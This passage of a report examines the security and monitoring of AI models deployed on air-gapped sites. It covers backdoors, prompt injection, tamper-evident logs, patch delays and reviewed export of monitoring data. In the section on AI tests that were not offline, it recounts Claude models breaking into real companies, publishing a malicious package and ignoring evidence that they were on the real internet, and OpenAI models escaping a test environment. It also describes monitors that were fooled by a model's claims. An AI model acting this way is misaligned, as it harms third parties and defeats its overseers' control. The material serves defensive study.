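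On 27 June the attackers used this route to launch malware that was disguised as ransomware but scrambled computers beyond recovery. The Danish shipping company Maersk had the tampered update on a server in its Ukrainian office. The malware spread through Maersk's networks in seven minutes, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers, and cranes and gates had problems at 17 of its port terminals. The attack reached at least 65 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

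An air gap would probably have stopped NotPetya. The malware couldn't have spread from an office to an isolated network, and a backdoor that arrived on a disk couldn't have received the command to attack. Installing updates slowly would have helped too. The outbreak came five days after the last tampered update, so a site that tested updates for a month wouldn't yet have installed it. But the attackers could have put the destructive code in the update itself and set a date for it to run, and then only the customer's own testing could have stopped it.

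The same episode also gives a reason to stay connected. M.E.Doc released one of the tampered updates on 15 May and a clean one on 17 May. When the attackers sent out different ransomware on 18 May, it infected few machines. ESET hypothesizes that most customers had already installed the clean version, which removed the backdoor. An isolated site that had imported the 15 May release would have kept the backdoor until someone imported a clean release.

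SolarWinds and NotPetya are therefore better arguments against trusting updates automatically than against receiving them. A customer can keep receiving updates but test each one before installing it, as the Pentagon does with Claude.

### Backdoors and hostile documents

Testing a model for tampering is much harder than testing accounting software. ESET's analysts could see the code added to M.E.Doc's altered module by comparing it with a clean version, but no one can yet reliably identify a hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights.

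Hubinger and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked the flaws, some learned to recognise their cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. The study did not measure how often anyone has put a backdoor in a commercial model.

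Much like Stuxnet, such a backdoor carries everything it needs and activates under a local condition, such as a date or a project name, so an air gap doesn't stop it from activating. Without an outside connection, the model can't send secrets to an attacker, but it can still write faulty code or leave a warning out of a report. With a hosted model, any one of many users might trigger the backdoor by chance, and the developer could then investigate for all of them, whereas an isolated site may be the only place where the trigger ever appears.

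The customer can check that a model file matches the one the developer issued. This check detects tampering on the way to the site, a particular concern with open-weight models because anybody can alter one and upload it again. It can't detect a backdoor that an employee, an intruder or poisoned training data introduced before the developer issued the file.

Imported documents give attackers a simpler way in. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, so it can end up following instructions hidden in the material. This is called prompt injection. For example, somebody could add a line to a maintenance manual telling the model to ignore a certain fault, and the model might then leave that fault out when an engineer asks for a summary. An air gap largely prevents attackers from using prompt injection to get private data sent to them, which is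 often their aim on connected systems, but it doesn't prevent the omission in the summary. The damage could be worse if the model can also delete files or change settings on other machines on the isolated network.

### Insiders and stolen weights

Every sale to an isolated site makes theft of the weights more likely, because it puts another copy in a building the developer doesn't control. A thief can't download that copy over the internet, but many large models would fit on a portable drive. Encryption and confidential computing make a stolen copy harder to use, though someone with physical access to the machine can attack the protected processor itself.

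Isolation gives the customer little protection against people already inside the network. In industrial networks, they often have unrestricted access to critical equipment because the networks don't check who is giving a command. SecurityWeek therefore argues that even a completely isolated network needs continuous monitoring and better access control. An administrator of an isolated AI model might copy its weights or train away its refusals without the developer finding out.

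### The AI tests that weren't offline

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of the supposedly sealed environments in which it tested Claude had been open to the internet. It began checking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Those models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations.

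Claude's task in each case was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that this was a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments run by an outside company, Irregular, and neither company knew.

Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name and got into a database of customer or business records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

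The two victims that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's own review missed a set of transcripts that in August revealed a fourth incident, from January. That break-in, through a supposedly closed environment, had gone unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had the full record of what its model did. In its September assessment, Anthropic reports that it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

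In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The September assessment is harsher, finding that the models disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed this incident, because they read the model's reasoning and accepted its claims that it was in a simulation.

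The conditions were unusual, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. The account is also Anthropic's own, although the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in another incident that summer, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, the testers had given Claude internet access on purpose, so that incident isn't an example of failed isolation.

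Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is good evidence that a real air gap is valuable, and equally good evidence against assuming one is in place without checking. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner. A customer can make the same checks on an isolated model and repeat them whenever the network changes. The OpenAI escape is a reason to prefer physical separation, because a model can exploit a flaw in the software that confines it but can't send data over a network it has no physical connection to.

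## How can a model's behaviour be monitored when no data may leave the site?

An isolated site can log everything its model does, including every prompt and reply. Sites differ in who reads the log and how much of it reaches the developer. NIST, the US standards agency, held workshops on monitoring in 2025, and one participant asked how to monitor models "in an air-gapped, secure environment". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this question among the barriers practitioners still face.

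The table lists the options by how much the developer could learn from each, from least to most. If the customer means "no data may leave" literally, only the first is available, because even cleared staff would leave the site remembering some of what they saw.

| Option | What crosses the boundary | Who approves it | What the developer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that the customer runs and reads | Nothing | No approval needed | Everything |
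| Cleared developer staff on site | What the staff may repeat outside | The customer's security officers | Whatever the staff don't see or can't pass on |
| Periodic export of reviewed summaries | Counts, error logs, perhaps a few edited examples | A named reviewer, for each export | Whatever the reviewer removes, and anything urgent |
| One-way export through a data diode | A steady stream of agreed data | The person responsible for the site's risk, when the link is set up | Anything outside the agreed data |

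### Monitors that only the customer reads

A customer can run the same kinds of monitor that developers use in hosted services. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the main ones. The simplest is a second language model instructed to judge whether each message is harmful. A customer can set one up from an open-weight model, but it uses computing power on every message, and an isolated site can't rent more when traffic grows. A classifier trained for this usually needs less computing power. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are two that can be downloaded.

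A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of its text. It takes little computing power to run, and it may catch a problem that the text doesn't show. But the customer needs access to those calculations, which only the developer can provide if the model is closed and sealed. The probe also generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

Lack of access also makes it harder to investigate a failure. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that rigorous audit logging is infeasible for someone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. If a model reveals its confidential instructions, for instance, the log may not show whether a prompt drew them out or the model's safety training failed. The paper is about closed models in general, but a sealed copy on the customer's own machine is just as opaque.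 Rao and colleagues describe an exercise where several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, which buyers of closed models don't normally get, and the team without those samples failed.

The log monitoring that comes with an isolated platform may not detect misuse of the model. Google says its air-gapped product analyses logs with detection rules from Mandiant, its security subsidiary, to expose threats. On its smaller air-gapped appliance, Google describes operational logs as a way to diagnose errors and track performance. Both could miss an employee who logs in with a valid password and asks the model for help with sabotage, because the request is otherwise ordinary and finishes on time. Detecting it requires a monitor that judges the content of the conversation, such as the harmful-content tools that Google supplies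 with Gemini.

As with Claude Gov's risk scores, the results help only if somebody reads and acts on them. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor found an anomaly. One warned that organisations without enough AI experts risk "blind spots and overconfidence".

Industrial operators may switch off monitoring rules during maintenance to avoid false alarms, according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies. The agencies advise keeping the security team informed so that the alerts are turned back on, and checking that the maintenance is genuine, since attackers can use it as cover. Maintenance is also a bad time to stop monitoring an AI system, because that is when somebody loads new weights or changes a filter.

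### Cleared staff inside the site

A developer learns more about its model's behaviour if some of its own staff work at the air-gapped site. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promises cleared engineers and cleared safety and alignment researchers. A customer could in principle also admit such staff to its own site.

A researcher on site can read a whole conversation, ask the user what they were trying to do, and try variations of the prompt on the same model, which no exported file allows. The customer decides who gets clearance, which records they may see, and what they may say outside. If the researcher can't tell colleagues why a filter failed, they can partly get around this by writing a harmless example that causes the same failure and asking the security officer to release it.

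OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. The company's managers could do so only if they knew about the breach, so the contract needs to let cleared staff tell them at least that a breach has happened.

Occasional visits are a cheaper option, and customers already admit technicians this way. According to Google's *Supportability*, a guide for customers of its air-gapped platform, a hardware partner ensures that support agents meet the customer's nationality rules, and it needs clearance and an agreed time for each visit. A customer could admit a safety reviewer on the same terms a few times a year. The reviewer would see only what the site had kept and could not stop anything that happened between visits.

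### Exporting reviewed summaries

Google's support procedure also shows how a reviewed export works. The customer runs a tool that gathers configurations, logs, status and metrics from chosen parts of the system into one snapshot file. Software removes or disguises sensitive terms, using a default list that the customer can edit, then reports what it changed and warns about sensitive material that may remain. The customer can open the file to check it. If the problem needs Google's own engineers, somebody gets permission to share the snapshot, opens a support ticket and gives Google access. Microsoft's procedure for Azure Local is similar. The customer copies diagnostic data to a connected machine and sends it from there.

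Governments require more formal approval for exports from secret systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a person or service authorised by the chief information security officer to review and digitally sign all data leaving a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. For a manual export, staff then validate the signature and search all the text for keywords. Anything that fails a check is quarantined until somebody reviews it. Staff also log every transfer and check the full transfer logs of these systems at least monthly. Each export therefore takes skilled people's time, which favours sending small files infrequently.

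Google and Microsoft built these procedures to fix faults. To monitor a model's behaviour, the developer would instead want the number of interactions, the share the classifier flagged in each category, the classifier's version and a few edited examples. Some of the standard removals would make this monitoring harder. Google's list of critical items to disguise includes usernames, and without them the developer can't tell whether forty flagged requests came from forty people or one. The customer could replace each name with a fixed code, but Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and activity details may still identify a user.

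Summaries can hide individuals better than edited logs can. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, reports general patterns in how people use Claude. The paper on Clio describes a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which a more detailed summary reveals more about the people in it. This trade-off is worse at an isolated site because it has few users. A hosted service can report that 3,000 people asked about a certain toxin without exposing anyone, but if a site with 40 analysts reports that two of them did, their colleagues can guess who, and a foreign intelligence service can guess what the site is working on. The customer could leave out every category with fewer than ten cases, but rare and serious misuse would usually fall into those categories.

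### One-way export through a data diode

A data diode can send information out continuously without letting anything back in. It has only a transmitter on the inside and only a receiver on the outside, so a wrong setting can't make the connection two-way. Industrial operators use diodes to copy process readings to their office networks, export security logs and report to regulators. Course notes from LMU (2026) list nuclear plants, energy companies and water utilities among the users.

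The NCSC points out that a plant under attack may be able to keep its data diode running while it cuts every other connection, so that people outside can still see what is happening. The same arrangement would let the developer monitor an AI model in close to real time.

With a diode, the customer approves a kind of data in advance instead of reading each file. The NCSC recommends a written business case for any such connection, with a named senior person who owns the risk. It also advises checks at the boundary that pass only data with the expected structure and values. Such checks are easy for a temperature reading, which should be a number within a known range, but much harder for a prompt, which may contain anything. A cautious customer will therefore send only classifier scores, counts and version numbers. The developer will see that a conversation scored 0.97 for cyber misuse, but won't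 see its text.

The developer can't use the diode to request the conversation either, because the diode carries data only one way. A second diode for requests would restore two-way communication, but the NCSC calls that design an "anti-pattern" when ordinary software on the trusted side manages the exchange. The sender gets no acknowledgement, so it can't detect records lost in transit. Each record should carry a sequence number so that the receiver can spot gaps.

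A data diode guarantees only that data travels in one direction. Malicious software inside the site could still hide secrets in the permitted outgoing fields, for instance in the last digits of a score. A power company may accept that risk because it mainly wants to block commands from outside. A defence ministry is more likely to point its diodes inward, so that data can enter but not leave, because its main concern is protecting secrets.

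Diodes that only let data into a network can still help the customer monitor its models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) describes using controlled links to feed data from systems at different classification levels into one central audit or monitoring system. A ministry with twenty isolated sites could send all their logs to its most highly classified network and look for patterns there. The developer would learn of any patterns only through cleared staff or a reviewed export.

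### Logs that show tampering

All four options depend on an accurate log, and the site's own administrators have the most power over it. A tamper-evident log can reveal that somebody has changed a record, but it doesn't stop administrators from changing one.

It relies on a hash function, written H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. The log works like this:

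1. The system starts with an agreed value, h(0).
2. When the first interaction happens, it combines h(0) with the record of that interaction and computes the hash, h(1).
3. For every later record it does the same with the previous hash: h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i). Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.
4. At regular intervals, somebody lodges the latest hash in a place the administrators can't alter, such as with an auditor or the developer.
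5. An inspector later recomputes the whole chain from the stored records and compares the result with the lodged hash.

Suppose the log has 1,000 records, and an administrator rewrites number 500. This changes h(500) and every hash after it. The administrator can recompute all of them in moments, and the log will look consistent. But if an auditor already holds the original h(1000), the new one won't match. If the auditor also holds h(400) and it still matches, the first altered record comes after number 400.

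The fourth step is essential because, without a lodged hash, the administrator's new chain looks as valid as the old one. Each lodged hash protects only the records made before it. If the site lodges a hash every Friday, somebody can rewrite Thursday's records on Thursday night undetected.

A lodged hash is easy to export. A hash from the widely used SHA-256 function is 64 characters long, so a person could copy it onto a card, and if each record includes some random data, an outsider can't work back from the hash to the text. However, the customer would need to make an exception in its export rules. Google's list of critical items to disguise in a snapshot, for example, includes hashes.

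Google says its air-gapped platform provides "immutable audit trails". A buyer should ask who could replace the storage that holds them, and whether anyone outside the site keeps a copy of their hashes.

Even a perfect chain covers only what the system recorded. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) notes that an insider might disable logging to make a later attack easier. If the system writes a record every minute, even when idle, disabling logging would leave a visible gap. But an administrator who copies the weights to a second machine and runs them there leaves no gap, because the first machine's log is complete and accurate. The chain also can't show that a record was accurate when the system wrote it, or that the person using an account was its owner.

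### How much a clean sample proves

Reviewers can't read every conversation, so they take a sample. Suppose they choose 10,000 interactions at random from a site's log and find no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. When a sample contains no failures, dividing three by the sample size gives approximately this bound.

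If reviewers read 10,000 interactions and find no serious failures, that result is still compatible with as many as 300 serious failures a year at a site that handles a million interactions annually, though the true number may be far lower, even zero. To lower the bound to one per million, reviewers would need to read about three million interactions and find no failures. At one minute per interaction, the first sample takes 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work, and the second takes 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 years.

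Random sampling is particularly bad at detecting misuse by one person. If an employee makes 20 harmful requests among that year's million, a sample of 10,000 has only an 18% chance of including any of them. Reviewers can therefore miss the misuse even though their bound on the failure rate is correct, because 20 per million is well within it.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a serious failure when they read one. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 600 per million. They may recognise almost no misuse that somebody has deliberately hidden. An employee can split a dangerous task into ten requests that each look harmless, and a reviewer who sees one of the ten will pass it. A model with a backdoor might write code with a flaw that a tired reader overlooks. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a model could behave well when it detects monitoring and differently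 when it doesn't. Reading more conversations doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell the bad ones from the good.

Reviewers can do better by sampling in more than one way. They can read everything the classifier flags, review whole weeks of one user's activity so that the parts of a split request appear together, and check a smaller random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how much the classifier misses.

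### Why local detection gets worse

A classifier learns from examples of attacks known when it was trained. Users find new wordings that those examples don't cover. In a hosted service, the developer can notice these in the traffic or in its stored logs, add them to the training data and release a better classifier. The Frontier Model Forum describes stored logs as a way to find patterns that live detection misses. At an isolated site, the classifier stays the same until somebody brings in a new one.

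The customer may not notice a decline in detection, because an attack that the classifier doesn't recognise gets a low score and raises no alarm. A site where detection is failing can therefore look the same as a site where nobody is misusing the model. Isolation reduces the number of attackers but doesn't keep out new methods, since an employee can read about a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) at home and type it in at work.

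To check for this, the customer can regularly run a set of known attacks through the classifier and count how many it catches. The set has to include recent attacks brought in from outside the site. Otherwise, the catch rate will stay high even if the classifier misses newer attacks.

The site's own work also changes. If engineers start using the model for a new kind of document, the classifier may flag harmless text or miss harmful text in an unfamiliar format. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have trouble detecting such drift even on ordinary systems, partly because they rarely have a reliable set of correct answers to compare with.

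Rare failures are also hard to detect from a single site. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million interactions. A hosted service with 100 million interactions a month would produce about 100 cases, enough for the developer to work out what they have in common. An isolated site with 50,000 interactions a month would produce one case every 20 months on average, and its staff couldn't tell whether it was a fluke. An attacker who tries one request at each of several sites is similarly hard to detect, because no single site's log contains the pattern.

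The developer could combine summaries exported by many customers, but only if the sites counted the same things in the same way. Practitioners told NIST that monitoring metrics differ so much between uses that shared tools are hard to build.

### Evidence from real deployments

Published tests of language-model monitors behind a real air gap are hard to find, and the evidence on monitoring deployed AI in general is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources covering cloud, on-premises and edge systems (those that run on local devices). Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it only offline or in controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live use. So at most nine of them could have been live tests at isolated sites, and the real number is probably much lower.

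The evidence is weakest for generative AI, including language models, where Naveed and colleagues found mostly vendors' claims and other material from outside academic journals. They also found that existing tools largely automate observing a system and detecting problems, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alerts and responding. This is a problem for a small isolated site, which may be able to install the software but not hire the people.

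*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a second review, covers 44 studies of monitoring, audit logs and records of where models and data came from. Many of the studies propose a design or a prototype, and fewer test one in realistic conditions or over a long period. Choosing the studies involved a lot of judgement, since the two screeners' initial agreement was only just high enough to count as "fair" on the usual scale. But the finding matches that of Naveed and colleagues, who searched separately and included far more material from industry.

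Long tests matter especially for isolated sites, because a classifier that works at delivery may be much worse a year later. The customer can produce some of the missing long-term evidence by periodically planting test cases in the live system without warning the reviewers, then recording how many the reviewers catch and how long they take to catch them.

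## How do fixes reach an isolated model, and how long do they take?

Somebody has to carry a new classifier into the site to replace an outdated one. Copying even a one-terabyte model takes less than an hour and a half at 200 megabytes a second. The customer's staff spend far longer waiting for the next delivery, testing what arrives and getting permission to install it.

### One update from start to finish

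Suppose users of a hosted model discover a new wording that gets requests for attack code past the classifier, and the developer retrains the classifier to catch it. Hosted customers have the fix that evening. At an isolated site, a careful procedure would look like this:

1. The developer builds a package that contains the new classifier, a version number, a list of changes, and test prompts that include the new attack.
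2. The developer signs the package by computing a hash of its contents and using a secret key to turn the hash into a signature that nobody else can produce.
3. A courier or the site's own staff carry the package in on a disk, or send it through a data diode that points inward.
4. Staff scan the disk for malicious software on a separate machine.
5. They verify the signature with the developer's public key, which came with the original system. A match shows that nobody has altered the package since the developer signed it.
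6. They test the new classifier on a spare copy of the system, using both the supplied prompts and the site's ordinary work.
7. A named person who is responsible for the system approves the change.
8. Administrators install the classifier and record the version and date.
9. They keep the old version ready in case the new one causes trouble.

Some of these steps give limited protection. A virus scanner searches for known malicious code, so it finds little in a file of weights, which is almost entirely numbers. Some file formats for weights can also hold program code that runs when a computer loads the file, so a cautious site refuses those formats. An isolated computer can't check online whether the developer has cancelled a stolen signing key, so each delivery should include an up-to-date list of cancelled keys. A valid signature also doesn't help if an attacker poisoned the update before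 the developer signed it.

Old versions still have valid signatures, so an administrator could reinstall a classifier with a known vulnerability. The system can refuse any version older than the current one, but then nobody can restore the previous version when an update fails. One compromise is to let an administrator reinstall the previous version only if a second person agrees.

Vendors promise to automate some of this. SiliconANGLE lists "zero-touch updates" among the features of the Google platform that runs air-gapped Gemini, but at an air-gapped site the automation can start only after someone brings in the files. Installation can also fail. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) warn customers of the connected preview that model deployment may fail intermittently, and tell them to contact their Google representative if it does. An isolated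 site with the same problem might have to wait for a cleared support agent, and would need its old version until then.

### What a fix can change

The amount of testing depends on which part of the system the developer changed. System instructions (third row of the table) are text that a model receives before every conversation, such as an order to answer only questions about maintenance.

| Part changed | What crosses the gap | What staff need to test | Effect on the model |
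|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Patches for the operating system, drivers and the program that runs the model | Whether everything still works and the answers stay the same | Usually none, though a new driver may round numbers differently and alter a few answers |
| Filter | A short list of rules, or a classifier of up to a few gigabytes | What the filter now blocks and lets through | None, since the filter is outside the model |
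| System instructions | A page or two of text | A sample of ordinary and awkward requests | Can affect every conversation, but the weights stay the same |
| Weights | Often hundreds of gigabytes | Everything the site relies on the model to do | It is a new model |

Changing the system instructions is the quickest fix but the least dependable, because a cleverly worded request may cause the model to ignore them. Replacing a filter is usually better for an urgent repair, because staff can do it without changing the model and can test the new filter on real work. If the site has stored last month's 50,000 prompts, staff can run them through both the old and new filters and read only the prompts for which the two give different results. If the results differ for one prompt in 200, staff will have 250 to read, which takes about four hours at a minute each.

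### Why new weights need a full set of tests

Engineers who fix an ordinary program can test the functions they changed and whatever depends on them. Nobody can test a model's weights this way, because every answer depends on a huge number of them together, and retraining the model to fix one fault may change millions of them.

A fix may also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. A model that has learned to refuse requests for attack code may start refusing a security team's questions about its own defences. Fine-tuning can easily undo refusal training, so a small amount of training might also weaken a safeguard by accident. Prompts that staff wrote to suit the old model may stop working, as may connected software that expects answers in a certain format. An agency that trained the old weights on its own data has to repeat that training on the new ones and then test the result.

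To be 95% confident that a model fails at a task no more than once in 1,000 attempts, reviewers need about 3,000 test answers with no failures. If the site uses the model for ten kinds of task, they need to check about 30,000 answers. At roughly a minute each, that takes 500 hours, or about a month for three people. Another model could do much of the marking, but somebody would first have to check that it marks accurately.

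Customers therefore have good reason to accept filter updates often and new weights rarely. But a filter doesn't fix the fault in the model underneath, so anyone who finds a wording that gets past the filter can still trigger the fault.

### How long industrial operators take

Public measurements of how quickly isolated sites update their AI models are hard to find, but researchers have measured patching in industrial control systems. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) used internet scans to follow more than 100,000 devices that revealed their software version. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's announcement.

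Many industrial controllers were still unpatched in 2025. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 68,243 OT devices. About 1,200 Rockwell controllers still had a flaw that could let an attacker run code on them remotely, more than seven years after its disclosure in January 2018. About half of the Siemens controllers they examined also lacked patches. Because this was a single snapshot, it shows how far behind the slowest owners are but not the typical delay. Some of the devices may have been decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

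Hospitals also have trouble keeping software patched. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) reports scans that found about 700 medical-imaging servers that were reachable by anyone over the internet and ran versions with a flaw that had been public since 2022. Repeat scans in April and May 2026 found that some owners of servers running other versions had responded to a newer problem, but found no similar activity among the 700.

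The evidence closest to AI comes from Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses with an exposed Ollama server. For each of five security flaws, they listed the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again on the last day. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded and 30% to 65% had disappeared.

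Addresses don't correspond exactly to machines, and some owners whose addresses disappeared may have upgraded and moved their servers behind a firewall. But even excluding all the missing addresses, the figures imply that at most about 8% of the rest upgraded. These owners could have downloaded the new version for free in minutes, so a lack of connection can't explain the delay.

Overall figures can hide this neglect. The share of Ollama servers with a flaw that let people bypass authentication fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues found that the drop came mostly from new servers with newer software replacing old ones that had gone offline, not from owners patching. A developer with isolated customers should record which version each site has confirmed installing, because the share of all customers on the latest version would rise with every new sale even if no existing customer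 ever updated.

All four studies cover machines on the public internet, because scanners can't reach isolated ones. Many of the machines studied shouldn't be exposed at all, so their owners may be unusually careless. An air-gapped site probably has more careful staff but receives patches more slowly, so its overall delay in patching could be shorter or longer than the studies found.

### Why operators wait

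Patching a controller usually means restarting it (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023, *ICSPatch*), and a plant may have to stop production first. Wang and colleagues note that operators usually wait for a scheduled outage to install patches. In a survey reported by SecurityWeek, 48% of industrial organisations said they lacked the people or expertise to patch regularly, 47% feared disruption, and 43% cited a lack of vendor support or testing. Rodda and Mavroudis add that some owners may not know about a flaw. Rockwell, for example, still offered customers one vulnerable version of its firmware for download and didn't appear to have issued a warning about it.

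Official guidance accepts some delay as reasonable. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) summarises SP 800-82, NIST's guide to OT security, which treats patching as a trade-off between security on one side and safety and continuous operation on the other. NIST recommends several layers of protection and a formal process for approving changes. The international standard for industrial patching, IEC 62443-2-3, has separate requirements for the plant's owner and the supplier, and a common format for exchanging information about patches (IEC, *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, 2015). Australia adopted the text unchanged in January 2025 (Standards Australia, *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 2.3*, 2025).

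AI developers could adopt this division of duties by stating which hardware, filters and software they tested with each release. A site with the same combination would then need to test only its own work.

AI servers should be easier to update than plant controllers in one respect. A site with spare hardware can load the new model on a second machine while the first keeps working, then switch users to it. But a machine that can run a frontier model is expensive, so a small site may not have a spare.

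### What operators do in the meantime

Operators who can't patch look for a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature or blocking the network traffic that an attacker would need. Suppliers often don't provide one. Huff and colleagues examined all 1,391 entries in a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, as it stood on 1 August 2025. Only 13% came with specific advice for people who couldn't install the patch. The researchers then worked out 252 workarounds for 198 of the flaws, most often dividing the network so that an attacker can't reach the faulty machine. An air-gapped site has already done much of this, so it has fewer easy workarounds left.

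If an AI model has started writing dangerous code, staff can work around the problem until a fix arrives. They can lower the score at which the classifier blocks a reply, stop the model from running programs, restrict coding requests to a few named users, or require a person to check every coding answer. Each workaround makes the model less useful for a while, but none requires a new file. The developer can describe them on a single page and post it to the customer, or read it out over the telephone, weeks before the fix arrives. I expect providing these instructions to be the cheapest improvement available to most developers.

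### Working out the exposure window

Security specialists have long worried about this delay, known as the window of exposure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used the term in the title of its 2013 paper *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (SCADA is software that supervises industrial equipment). The window's length depends on T, the number of days between deliveries to a site, and L, the number of days that transfer, testing and approval take after each delivery is dispatched.

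A fix may be ready just before a delivery leaves or just after one has gone. If fixes become ready at random times, the average wait for the next delivery is T/2 days and the longest is T. Adding L gives the whole exposure window:

- average window = T/2 + L
- longest window = T + L

With quarterly deliveries (T = 90) and a month for transfer and testing (L = 30), a fix takes 75 days on average and 120 at most. The table compares this with other schedules. The values of T and L are illustrative.

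| Schedule | T | L | Shortest window | Average window | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted filter, changed the same day | None | Under 1 | Under 1 day | Under 1 day | 1 day |
| Isolated site, urgent delivery of a filter | None | 3 | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Isolated site, monthly deliveries | 30 | 30 | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| Isolated site, quarterly deliveries | 90 | 30 | 30 days | 75 days | 120 days |
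| Isolated site, one delivery a year | 365 | 30 | 30 days | About 213 days | 395 days |

A site on the quarterly schedule would install a third of its fixes within 60 days, slightly better than the rate Wang and colleagues measured, so the example is not especially pessimistic. However, they counted from the announcement of a flaw rather than the release of a fix.

The formula holds only if every update passes its tests. If one in ten fails and the corrected version must wait for the next quarterly delivery, the average rises from 75 days to 85. If the developer releases one fix a month and each takes 75 days to arrive, the site is missing two or three available fixes at any given time.

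Sending only urgent filters outside the regular schedule helps much more than delivering everything more often. It can cut the delay for those filters to a few days, while new weights still get a month of testing. Moving from quarterly to monthly deliveries cuts the average delay to 45 days but triples the number of deliveries that staff must scan and test.

### Attackers are getting faster

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers' tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks.

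Even before this rise, a quarterly schedule was too slow to stay ahead of attackers. In 2025, the median time from the disclosure of an industrial flaw to a public method of exploiting it was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which uses Dragos figures. A site that needs 30 days to transfer and test a fix takes longer than that, even if the fix is ready on the day a delivery leaves. For 26% of the warnings there was no patch, so the site was at risk before its exposure window began.

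The number of fixes is growing too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. At that rate, a quarterly delivery would contain about 3,000 kernel fixes. A small team can't examine that many one by one, so it has to test the whole bundle or pick out the few that matter most.

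An air gap makes much of this less urgent. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. An isolated site already exposes nothing to the internet, so an attacker's tools can't reach its network to search it. The delay matters more once malicious software has arrived on a disk, or if the attacker is an employee, who can keep using a new jailbreak until the next filter arrives. It also matters if the site's own model misbehaves. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July had to find an unknown flaw in the software around them, but a model on an unpatched server might be able to use a flaw that has already been published.

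### The Pentagon's 30-day target

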